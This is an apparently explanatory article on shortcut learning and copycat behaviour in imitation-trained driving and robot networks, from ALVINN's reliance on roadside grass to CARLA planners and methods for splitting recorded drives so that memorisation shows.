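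The strength of a pattern also determines when networks with more layers learn it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights. Ordinary gradient descent learns the main patterns in the data one by one, strongest first, and the delay before it learns each one is inversely proportional to that pattern's strength. An idealised version of Muon, a newer training method, learns all of them at the same speed and finishes the weakest first. That would help a network learn a faint road, but the paper also cites evidence that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features.

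Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple rules first, and sometimes nothing else. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested it on artificial data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each allowed perfect accuracy. The trained networks used only the simple one. When the experimenters randomised that feature, the networks did no better than chance, even though they had enough data and capacity to learn the others.

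One reason is that a network gets little further training signal from examples it already handles well. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows this for cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing between classes. Training can lower the loss using some of the predictive features without the network ever learning the rest. As a remedy, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes training a network, finding the strongest directions in its weights, and training again with those directions blocked. This uncovered more features in one extreme test case, but the paper reports no known general solution.

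*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In one experiment, the true feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks with hidden layers relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

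Linear models showed little of this bias. This limits what the two-input example can prove, because its network is linear and eventually stops relying on the cue. Hermann and colleagues found that one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce the bias, so even a network as simple as ALVINN could have it. Longer training may reduce such a network's reliance on the cue without eliminating it.

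In one experiment, an image network was trained on pictures containing a circle and a square, whose colours indicated the answer. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide. A driving network may similarly rely on the verge, which can fill a corner of the picture, more than on a lane line that covers a few pixels.

Reliability and strength can also make up for each other. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that training learns the cue first whenever

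$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

Here β_s is the strength of the cue, β_c is the strength of the true feature, and α is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the right answer. If a verge matched the steering in 95% of frames, it would only have to be about 11% stronger than the road for the network to learn it first.

The misleading cue can also be an imbalance in the training data rather than an object in the picture. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the large number of land birds in the photographs of waterbirds and land birds acted as another shortcut. In driving data, the large share of straight road could do the same.

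### Would more driving data help?

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as describing the data in as few bits as possible. A complex rule takes more bits to describe than a simple one but leaves fewer errors to correct. It saves only a little on each example, so it shortens the total description only when there are enough examples. On partly synthetic data, neural networks switched from shortcuts to complex features in the order this theory predicts.

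In an invented driving case, a rule based on the verge takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per example. A rule based on the road takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. Beyond 2,500 independent examples, the road rule needs fewer bits in total, counting both the description and the remaining uncertainty. At one independent example for every 4 seconds of driving, as in the earlier estimates, collecting that many takes nearly three hours.

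Extra hours of driving help only if they include places where following the verge would steer the car wrong. Another lap of the same road would not correct the network's reliance on the verge, and a test on that lap would not reveal it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recommends a rule adapted from animal psychology for judging a good score: a network should not be credited with a more advanced ability if a shortcut is enough to explain its performance.

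### ALVINN, the grass and the bridge

The features ALVINN learned depended closely on its training roads. When all the simulated roads had the same width, Pomerleau found that the 1988 network's hidden units acted as templates for whole roads. One unit responded to a light-coloured road either slightly left or slightly right of centre, and supported a gentle turn in either direction. When the widths varied, a typical unit responded only to the left edge of the road. One edge alone is compatible with many steering directions, so the network had to combine that unit's output with the output of units that detected the right edge.

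Whole-road templates were a sensible solution for roads of one width. They would be misleading on a wider road, but the training data had no wider roads, so training did not penalise the templates.

Pomerleau also delayed an easy cue when training the 1988 network. One input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one output had to indicate the same for the current image. The two almost always matched, so the network could have copied the input to the output. Pomerleau set the input at random early in training and supplied the real value only after the network had learned to judge brightness from the image.

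*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) confirms the popular story that ALVINN learned to steer by the grass beside the road and failed at a bridge. The network had trained on less than two miles of a divided highway, with grass on the left throughout. The grass formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the camera image. The triangle was larger the further left the van was, so its size was a good guide to how far right to steer. The network gave large weights to the pixels in the upper corners and mostly ignored the centre and bottom of the image.

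On test images with a guardrail in place of the grass, the steering error more than doubled. On the highway, the van drove about four miles before it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along its edge. There it swerved sharply, and the safety driver had to take over. Before that, it had often swerved slightly towards or away from other vehicles, depending on how bright they were against the background.

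Pomerleau first tried a standard remedy, adding independent random noise to every pixel during training, but this made the results worse. The noise hid the thin lane markings and left the large patch of grass visible, making the misleading cue even easier to detect relative to the reliable one.

The successful remedy imitated the changes that happen beside a road. In three out of four training presentations, the program either changed the brightness of an existing region of the image or added a new region, usually near an upper corner. The shape of a new region was based partly on the network's weights, so it resembled something the network might respond to. After this training, the network mainly used the line on the left of its lane, and steered about as accurately with a guardrail in view as without one. It passed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles without human intervention. The run ended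 when the width of the road changed significantly.

Pomerleau doubted that a longer recording would have done as well. Grass is a good guide over many miles of highway and fails only in a few places, such as bridges. A network can therefore lower its total error by following the grass almost everywhere, even if its errors are large in those few frames. Giving large errors extra weight would increase the influence of the bridge frames, but it would also train the network to copy the driver's occasional mistakes.

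### What robot arms add

Researchers can more easily control which cue goes with which action in robot experiments. Xing and colleagues took π0, a large robot network already trained on other data, and trained it on 40 new demonstrations. In 20 of them, the arm picked up a tissue bag and the left-hand camera supplied the image. In the other 20, it picked up a snack bag and the right-hand camera supplied the image. Both bags were always on the table, and a written instruction named the one to pick up.

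When the experimenters swapped the cameras, the arm succeeded in 20% of trials. It often fetched the bag paired with the camera in use during training, whatever the instruction. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised success to 75%. Instead generating artificial images of each demonstration from the other camera's position raised it to 55%. These percentages are rough because each condition had only ten trials, but the improvement is large.

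More variety in the training data does not always help. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the task exactly.

Their theory has a similar catch. It measures the link between relevant and irrelevant features with normalised mutual information, which is 0 for no link and 1 for a perfect one. For two equally large recordings with nothing in common, the formula is

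$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where C is the total variety within the recordings, in bits. Suppose one drive has only left bends in sunshine and the other only right bends in rain. If each drive has a single kind of bend and a single kind of light, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common kinds of each in both drives, C is 8 and the measure falls to a third. But the mutual information itself is still 1 bit, because the light still reveals which way the road bends. The measure falls only because there is more variety to compare it with. Breaking the link requires some left bends in the rain and some right bends in the sun.

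Finding the cue that misleads a network can be harder than correcting the problem. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book out horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In training, the horizontal pulls had a white background, so the robot often pulled horizontally when it saw white, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. One diagnostic method appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present in them but did not cause them. Another traced the failures to the training demonstrations with a white background, and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%. An engineer investigating why ALVINN swerved could similarly have blamed the bridge instead of the network's reliance on grass.

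Each of these fixes addressed a single cue. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews such failures in driving and robotics, including networks that copy the previous action. It concludes that each failure has needed either its own fix or the more labor-intensive option of having an expert correct the robot as it acts. It also concludes that no one has shown that a fix for one failure works for another.

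### Steering at the next navigation point

Engineers sometimes supply the shortcut themselves. Many planners in CARLA receive their route as a series of navigation points in the middle of the lane, about 30 m apart on average. These planners are much larger than ALVINN, but they can learn an equally simple rule: head for the next point. That is nearly always right because the expert's recorded path always passes through the points.

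In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) pushed cars out of their lanes and found that the planners steered straight for the nearest target point. This brought the car back into its lane when the point was close, but when the point lay beyond a bend, the car cut the corner and drove into the opposite lane.

The shortcut can improve a planner's results. A planner with navigation points completed 84% of its routes on average, against 56% for one that received only commands such as "turn right". The points corrected small steering errors, so the first planner never strayed far from its route, while the second had no equivalent correction.

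TransFuser, one of the tested planners, detected the road even when it cut corners. It also drew a map of the road from above, which was quite accurate even when the planned path left the lane. Jaeger and colleagues suspected that this information didn't reach the planning part because the network averaged its grid of image features into a single list, which discarded their positions. When they replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, which keeps the positions, route completion rose to 93% and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per km. Adding shifted and rotated training images reduced these collisions to 0.10 per km.

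Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, found that the shortcut persisted in a later version of TransFuser that already had a transformer decoder. If the next point was in a neighbouring lane, the car steered sharply towards it regardless of traffic. They give two reasons. A single point gives too little information about the route to show how a lane change should unfold, so driving straight at it is a convenient rule. The network also received the point in a small recurrent layer after most of the processing, so the point could hardly interact with information about the scene.

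They removed that layer and fed the point in earlier, alongside the scene features. They then supplied the previous, current and next points instead of a single point. The table shows driving scores out of 100, averaged over three training runs. The score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

| Version | Longest6 v2 (routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (routes of about 150 m) |
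|---|---|---|
| One point, late | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| One point, early | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three points, early | 42.1 | 89.3 |

On the long routes, the gain from using three points is smaller than the variation between training runs, so most of the clear improvement there came from moving the point earlier. The cars also strayed from their routes more often, because Nguyen and colleagues had weakened a bad habit of snapping back to the next point, which had made up for the cars' poor recovery from mistakes.

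### Cues left in by the expert or the software

An expert that always behaves the same way can also create misleading cues. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) studied a planner that receives a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. Its expert pulled out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane was clear, and the training data included only successful manoeuvres. In the training data, a car that had begun to turn could therefore always continue safely. When the researchers rotated the planner's car by 10–15° with traffic approaching, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. Training with small random shifts and rotations reduced the effect but did not remove it.

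The same planner avoided roadworks by responding to the traffic cones and ignoring the large warning sign in front of them. CARLA's roadworks always had cones, so the planner could avoid the roadworks without learning that the sign was an obstacle. With the cones removed, it planned a path straight into the sign.

Recording software can leave even clearer cues. The green lane points in Kieto's training images were bright and sharply defined, which probably made them far easier to detect than the edge of a grey road. At junctions they followed the first branch listed in the map, even if the autopilot was about to take another. So they were a strong cue that was occasionally wrong, much like the one in the two-input example, and the errors came just before turns.

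The simulator also drew the points while Kieto's network was driving, so the network's hours without a collision don't show whether it could drive without the points. Even if Kieto erased them from the images, the network would still receive the same path as numbers. Finding out how much the network relies on each input would require removing each in turn, which Kieto lists as future work.

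## Why would a network copy the driver's last action instead of watching the road?

A driver's hands move very little in a twentieth of a second, so a network can predict the next steering angle well by repeating the last one. The last action is a misleading cue, like the grass beside ALVINN's highway. It is harder to avoid because each action resembles the one before in any recording of smooth driving, whereas the grass stopped at a bridge. This relationship changes once the network takes over, because the last action is then the network's own. Researchers call the resulting fault copycat behaviour.

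### A 5% error without a camera

Let σ² be the variance of the steering angle, and ρ the correlation between the angle in one frame and the next. The mean squared error of repeating the last angle is

$$E\bigl[(a_t-a_{t-1})^2\bigr]=\sigma^2+\sigma^2-2\rho\sigma^2=2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

With the 2-second correlation time of the earlier examples, ρ is 0.975 at 20 Hz. Copying the last action then gives an error of 2(1 − 0.975) = 5% of the variance, compared with 100% for the best constant answer, and requires no image. At lower frame rates the error would be larger, about 10% at 10 Hz and 44% at 2 Hz.

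In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) propose that a network will copy past actions only if the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the network can recover the past ones from its inputs. Many driving networks meet the second condition because they receive the car's speed or several successive images, which show how the car has been moving. A single 960-pixel ALVINN picture contains much less information about past actions.

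Wen and colleagues illustrate the fault with a car at a red light. If the wait lasts 30 seconds, the recording holds 600 frames of braking before the driver presses the throttle. A rule that repeats the last action is wrong in only one frame, when the driver responds to the green light. When the same rule controls the car, the last action is always "brake", so the car never starts.

A car driven by a network that predicts the average action would not start moving either. The driver is still braking in 599 of the 600 frames that follow a braking frame. If the driver presses the throttle to 60% in the remaining frame, the average throttle is 0.1%, too little to move the car.

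Partial copying is milder when the action is steering. Suppose a network's output is 95% the last angle and 5% the correct one. On the recording, its error is about 4.5% of the variance. When the network is driving and the car reaches a bend that needs 10° of steering, each frame closes only a twentieth of the remaining gap between the current angle and 10°. After one second the angle has reached 6.4°, and a car at 30 mph has travelled 13 m. With 80% copying, the angle would get that far in a quarter of a second, which might do no harm.

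### From ALVINN to the brake light

In 1988, Pomerleau set ALVINN's road-brightness input at random early in training to discourage the network from copying it. When the van drove, the program fed the network's brightness output back in as the input for the next image. A network that had only learned to copy would have kept repeating its first value, even if the road changed from light to dark. Pomerleau does not report training a version without this precaution, so its effect is unknown.

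Three decades later, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described the general problem with an invented example. Two networks learn to brake from the same recording. One receives a view of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recording well. On the road, the first network brakes only if the light is already on, so it does not stop for a pedestrian. The second has no light to rely on, so it learns to brake for the pedestrian.

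Their causal diagram shows why the light correlates with braking. Arrows run from the previous situation and the previous action to every part of the present observation. Further arrows run to the driver's present action from the parts that influence it, which include the pedestrian but not the brake light. The light still correlates with present braking because a moment ago the pedestrian was already in the road and the driver was already braking. The same correlation exists in held-out recordings, so validation error does not reveal that the network relies on the light. The correlation breaks when the network drives, because the network's own braking then controls the light.

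An intervention would show whether the light or the pedestrian causes the driver to brake. Switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake, but a pedestrian stepping into the road would. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a network can predict the driver's response to all such interventions only if it has the right causal diagram.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" compares identical networks trained on the same demonstrations, with or without the last action as an input, in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the last action appeared as a small number drawn on the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the last action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, the network that was shown the number scored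 lower even though its validation loss was also lower.

For driving, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The two networks were identical except that only one received the car's past positions. Perplexity measures how poorly a network predicts the held-out actions.

| Input | Held-out perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
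|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with past positions predicted the driver better but covered about half the distance. It did worse on all three driving measures, though the collision counts vary too much to be conclusive on their own.

De Haan and colleagues address this by testing which inputs the network should ignore. They first train one network to work with any subset of its inputs by switching off a random selection at each training step and telling the network which ones are off. Then they let it act with different subsets and record the total score of each attempt. They use linear regression to estimate how much each input adds to the score, and in later attempts they favour the inputs that seem to help.

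An image has too many pixels for this, so they compressed each Pong screen into 30 numbers. That still allows over a billion subsets, but the regression only has to estimate one weight per number. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, object that the computation the method needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. This seems too harsh, because the regression doesn't try every subset. The regression's weakness is that it assumes the inputs' contributions add up, so it could miss two inputs that help only in combination.

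On the two control tasks, the method identified the right inputs within tens of attempts and recovered most of the lost performance. In Pong, the experimenters randomised the numbers the method had marked as irrelevant and turned the result back into pictures. The drawn digit changed, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were. A variant that used an expert's actions instead of scores failed on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues did not try the method on driving, which would need a simulator because many faulty networks would have to control the car.

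### Cars that stop and do not start again

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* found the same fault in a more realistic setting. Its benchmark, NoCrash, has 25 routes in CARLA, which a network must drive on empty roads, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. The benchmark uses two towns and six kinds of weather, and the training data leaves out one of the towns and two kinds of weather. A run fails if the car hits anything with more than a set force or runs out of time. Red-light violations do not end a run, and the benchmark counts them separately.

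The network received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. Its image-processing part had 34 layers, far more than PilotNet. Although it had no record of earlier frames, it learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, because a stationary car in the training data almost always stays stationary in the next frame. Cars that had stopped, for example at a red light, often failed to start again. The paper calls this the inertia problem, and counts a failed run as a case of it if the car stood still without any throttle for at least the last eight seconds.

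As a partial remedy, the experimenters gave the network a second output, trained to predict the car's speed from the image alone. Both outputs shared the same image-processing layers, so those layers had to detect visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

| Traffic | Training town and weather: without speed prediction | With | New town and weather: without speed prediction | With |
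|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

Speed prediction helped in every condition, but some cars still failed to restart. The table counts all failures together, so part of the gain may come from generally better image features rather than less reliance on speed.

The experimenters trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of runs that failed because of inertia rose with the amount of data, and the 10-hour networks did best in most conditions. The extra hours came from the same expert program in the same small town, so they mostly added examples of ordinary driving, including standing still, and few new reasons to start moving.

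Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Over twelve runs, the paper estimates a variation in success of 42% in dense traffic. Starting from a network already trained to recognise everyday photographs reduced this only to 38%, but it cut the variation on empty roads from 23% to 4%. Of two networks trained on the same 10 hours of data, one often ran into other vehicles, while the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. An engineer who trained only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion about whether the data or the design causes stalling.

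Samsami and colleagues point out that a network that uses more throttle stalls less but is more likely to hit other cars. They therefore add the percentage of runs lost to stalling to the percentage lost to collisions. If they counted only stalls, a method could appear to fix copying just by making the car drive faster.

### Does hiding the past cure it?

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a planner developed at Waymo, a self-driving car company. The planner receives a drawing of the road from above, with a trail of dots for the car's current and past positions, going back up to eight seconds. The engineers were concerned that it would learn to stop at a stop sign only if the dots showed the car already slowing down, so they erased all the dots except the current position in a random half of the training examples. They also removed recordings in which the car stood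 still for a long time, which would weaken the link between standing still and staying still.

The finished planner behaved correctly in 20 simulated scenes with and without a stop sign, and in 20 with and without other vehicles. But Bansal and colleagues hid the past in this way in every version they tested, so the experiments do not show how much hiding it helped. Without the dots, however, the planner was very uncertain how far ahead the car would be at the next step, because nothing else in its input gave the car's speed.

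Random hiding may also fail because the planner can detect whether the dots are present. It could learn to use the road when they are missing and copy when they are present. The dots are always present in use, so such a planner would still copy.

Wen and colleagues instead try to remove the last action from the network's internal features. One part of their network turns the observations into a short list of features, and another turns the features into an action. A third part, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the features, while the first part is trained to make that prediction fail. The next action is usually so similar to the previous one that removing everything about the previous action would also remove most of what the network needs. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so removing information that the two actions share doesn't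 make its predictions worse.

They tested this on six simulated robots, with networks that received the joint positions from the last two frames but not the joint speeds. The most revealing results are for the one-legged Hopper, where they compared ordinary cloning with a version that adds only the adversary.

| Hopper | Ordinary cloning | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Error in recovering the previous action from the features (× 10⁻³) | 0.38 | 5.97 |
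| Error in predicting the next action on held-out data (× 10⁻³) | 0.89 | 9.48 |
| Reward when controlling the robot | 293 | 683 |

Adding the adversary increased held-out error more than tenfold but also more than doubled the robot's reward. This is strong evidence that much of the original network's accuracy came from copying. The full method, which also limits how much information the features can carry, raised the reward to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. But Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement so far with images as input.

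*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) splits the network into two parts. A memory part receives the current image and six earlier ones, and learns to predict only the change from the last action to the next. Copying the last action doesn't help with this task, because it would mean always predicting a change of zero. A second part receives the current image and the memory part's features, and chooses the action. Training the second part cannot alter the memory part, so it cannot turn the memory into a store of past actions.

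They compared this with other remedies on NoCrash, without giving any of the networks the car's speed. Each network drove 25 routes in the training town in four kinds of weather, which makes 100 runs. The table shows the number of successful runs, averaged over three networks of each type. DAgger needs more than recorded data, because an expert has to label the situations that the network itself gets into.

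| Method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 37.6 | 13.1 |
| Current and earlier images | 67.1 | 34.1 |
| Earlier images hidden at random | 70.1 | 35.6 |
| Adversary | 58.0 | 31.2 |
| Extra weight on frames where the action changes unexpectedly | 74.4 | 41.9 |
| DAgger | 69.7 | 42.7 |
| Predicting the change in action | 78.1 | 52.0 |

Here the earlier images more than doubled success in dense traffic, the opposite of Wang and colleagues' result. A driver needs to know the car's own speed and that of other vehicles, and a single image shows neither. But in many of the failures with earlier images, the car stopped for an obstacle and never restarted. Because the earlier images both helped and misled the network, removing them would have been a poor remedy. Hiding them at random made almost no difference, and the adversary slightly worsened the results.

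Predicting the change worked best, but the reason is not entirely clear. Chuang and colleagues also trained a version whose memory part had to predict the previous action itself, which should have filled the memory with the wrong information. That version still completed 47.0 runs in dense traffic, only 5 fewer than the main version and 13 more than ordinary cloning with earlier images. Much of the gain may therefore come from training the two parts separately. The predicted change also cannot drive the car by itself, since the car failed every run when the experimenters simply added that change to the last action.

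### What if the recording leaves out the cause?

De Haan and colleagues assume that the cause of the driver's action is somewhere in the observation and that the network relies on the wrong part. More recent work considers causes missing from the recording. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a program without data on the season may infer that higher prices increase sales.

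Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish two kinds of missing cause. The expert knows about one kind, as when a driver hears a siren that the camera does not record. The other kind is a disturbance that the expert does not take into account, such as wind. They write the recorded action as

$$a_t=\pi_E(s_t,u^o_t)+u^\varepsilon_t$$

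where π_E is the expert's rule, s_t is the recorded situation, u^o_t is what only the expert knows, and u^ε_t is the disturbance.

A disturbance that lasts for more than one frame can lead the network to copy the last action. If a gust of wind turns the steering wheel by 2° for half a second, the last action includes the extra 2° and the next recorded action probably will too, so a cloned network lowers its error by continuing it. In still air, the network may then continue a 2° mistake of its own as if a gust had caused it. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because continuing the 2° is the best prediction of the next recorded action.

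If no disturbance lasts longer than k frames, anything that happened more than k frames ago is unrelated to the present disturbance. Shao and colleagues therefore train a model to generate the recent past and the next action from this older history, then train the network on the generated examples, in which the disturbance no longer distorts what the network learns about the expert's rule.

With 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, this method worked better than cloning on a ticket-pricing task and three simulated robots. Shao and colleagues did not test it on driving. Performance fell as the disturbances grew from 1 step to 20. At 20 Hz, 20 steps last only one second, and many gusts last longer. The method also needs an upper limit on how long disturbances last, and engineers generally can't verify that limit from the data.

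They interpret the brake-light example differently, describing the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. If the camera shows the hazard, masking the light is enough. If a parked van hides the pedestrian from the camera, masking the light leaves the network with no sign that it should brake. The best available evidence may then come from the past, such as a view of the pedestrian walking behind the van two seconds ago. Hiding the past would make this network worse, whereas Shao and colleagues' method relies on the past. They acknowledge that the earlier papers address a different practical problem, in which the observations contain the causes.

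Samsami and colleagues' method compresses a view from above into 128 numbers and keeps those whose past values improve the prediction of the car's speed. Only two remained, and the resulting planner reduced stalling by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods. But the test identifies true causes only if the 128 numbers include everything that influences the speed. If a pedestrian were missing from the view, a brake light could pass the test because it would be the best remaining predictor of braking.

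### Checking the frames where the driver acts

Two checks for copying need only recorded data. In the first, Chuang and colleagues took frames in which the car was moving and the network rightly chose to keep going, and replaced all the earlier images with copies of the current one. This makes the car appear to have been standing still, so a network that copies should switch to stopping. Ordinary cloning did so in 40.9% of these frames, the network trained with extra weight on unexpected changes in 23.0%, and the one that predicted changes in 16.2%. The networks that switched less often also did better in simulation, although three types of network are too few to establish a rule. Some of the stops may also have been reasonable, because repeating the current image makes a moving car ahead look stationary too.

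The second check compares the network with a rule that repeats the last action, and measures error separately on frames where the action changes. In an invented recording of 1,000 frames, the steering angle changes by 0.1° in 900 frames and by 2° in the other 100. The table shows the mean absolute error.

| Frames | Number | Repeat last action | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.29° | 0.33° | 0.60° |
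| Steady | 900 | 0.10° | 0.15° | 0.60° |
| Changing | 100 | 2.00° | 1.90° | 0.60° |

Network A's overall error is little more than half of network B's. But when the angle changes, network A is barely more accurate than the rule, so it is probably copying the driver's last action. Network B is less precise on steady stretches but follows the changes.

Real recordings can be just as unbalanced. In the CARLA data that Chuang and colleagues used, steering and acceleration each range from −1 to 1. The squared change from one frame to the next was below 0.001 in 68.8% of frames and at least 0.1 in only 9.0%. An average over all frames therefore mostly measures how well a network predicts that nothing will change. Giving extra weight to unexpected changes during training helps, which also suggests that the frames containing them matter for driving.

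Halfway through a turn, a network can beat the rule of repeating the last action by continuing the recent steering trend, without using the image. Beating the rule on changing frames therefore does not prove that a network uses the road. The most informative frames are those where the driver begins to turn after at least a second of steady steering, or pulls away from a standstill. Selecting changes that continue for about half a second helps exclude small twitches of the wheel.

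One frame after the driver presses the throttle, the network's inputs may already show this, and a copying network will then predict throttle too. The check should therefore give credit only for predictions made before the driver's new action can appear in the inputs. It should also accept a prediction made slightly before the driver acts, because a driver may take a moment to react to a green light.

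## How should recorded drives be divided so that memorisation shows?

The checks for copying need frames that are new to the network, and a random split of a recording does not provide them. Suppose a program assigns each frame to the training data with a probability of 80% and otherwise to the validation data. The chance that the frames immediately before and after a validation frame are both also in the validation data is 0.2² = 4%, so 96% of validation frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. If we count two frames on each side, the share is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%.

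Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a network that has memorised a frame can score as well on its neighbour as a network that has learned to follow the road. Setting aside more frames for validation hardly helps, because even if half were chosen at random, 75% of those would still have an immediate neighbour in the training data.

*Event-based Vision meets Deep Learning on Steering Prediction for Self-driving Cars* (2018) warns that random division gives "over-optimistic estimates", and instead alternates 40 seconds of training data with 20 seconds of test data. Only a fifth of the test frames are within 2 seconds of a training frame. But each test block is still between two training blocks from the same drive, usually in the same light.

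Engineers still use random splits. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an engineer describes pooling images from several vehicles and randomly assigning 70% to training and 30% to validation. The warning sign was surprisingly good performance in situations with little data.

### From later minutes to new places

Each split in the table below holds out something different, so each exposes different faults.

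| Held out | Can expose a network that | Can miss a network that |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | has not fitted the recording | has memorised the drives |
| Later part of each recording | has memorised single moments | relies on that day's light or surroundings |
| Whole drives | relies on something peculiar to one drive | has memorised streets that several drives share |
| Whole places | has memorised streets | relies on a cue found in every place |
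| New weather, driver or vehicle | relies on the recording conditions | relies on a cue that survives the change |

How to divide the drives depends on where the network will be used. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of small drones, points out that a random split can be valid for some questions, such as filling gaps in a recording, but not for predicting a new flight. For a shuttle that only drives one campus loop, drives of that loop on other days are a fairer test than drives in another town.

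Kieto's CARLA network is an example of the second row. Kieto trained on the first 70% of each recording and validated on the last 30%, splitting left turns, right turns and straight driving separately. If a recording contains one 4-second turn, the turn's first 2.8 seconds go into training and its last 1.2 seconds into validation. The validation data therefore omit the start of the turn, which is the most informative part for detecting copying. The network also receives five frames at a time, so the first validation example after a boundary can share four of its five frames with a training example. Kieto says this split measures "interpolation to unseen moments of seen routes" and uses it only to check the fit.

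The difference between the first three rows can be large. Musgrove, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPEST*, tested networks that identify which of ten people is driving from signals such as steering and pedal use. Each person had made four drives. The table compares a small standard network with their own design. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Split | Small standard network | TEMPEST |
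|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Last 20% of each drive | 70–86% | 79–94% |
| Whole drives | 25–55% | 41–66% |

The two networks look equally good on the random split, although one is clearly better on new drives. The drops in performance on new drives would probably be smaller for steering, because the right steering angle changes throughout a drive. Each drive here has only one driver, so anything peculiar to a drive can identify the driver.

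A random split can also conceal over-training. *Protocol before progress* (2026) compares splits for networks that predict the paths of ships. The errors of two networks, relative to a constant-velocity rule, looked 23–30% lower on a random split than on ships absent from training. One network's validation error on separate ships was lowest at the 14th pass through the data and then rose, but on the random split it kept falling until the 29th. An engineer who used the random split to decide when to stop would have trained this network for about twice as long as was useful.

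Splitting by drive leaves far fewer independent test cases than frames. *FLINT* (2026) trains networks of 197,633 weights to judge where an off-road vehicle can go. It splits its 49 recordings by run so that near-duplicate frames don't end up on both sides of the split. The 15% used for validation is about 15,600 frames but only about seven runs, so one unusual run could noticeably change the score.

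Even when recordings are split by whole drives, a test drive can cover some of the same places as a training drive. *Mind the Privileged-to-Camera Gap* (2026) holds out 1,494 simulated routes for its final test, but notes that the towns, weather and simulator are not new. A training route and a test route through the same town may share a street, and a network that memorised the street in training can use that memory in the test.

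### How much is it worth to have seen the street before?

An early measurement came from mapping networks, which draw the lane lines, road edges and crossings around a car from its camera images. These networks are much larger than the ones considered here. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) examined two widely used sets of recordings, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. The standard splits kept each drive whole, but the cars had repeatedly driven the same streets. The table shows how the score of one network, MapTRv2, changed on a scale from 0 to 100 when they separated training and test data by place.

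| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames within 5 m of a training frame, original split | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| Score, original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Score, new areas of the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Score, other cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

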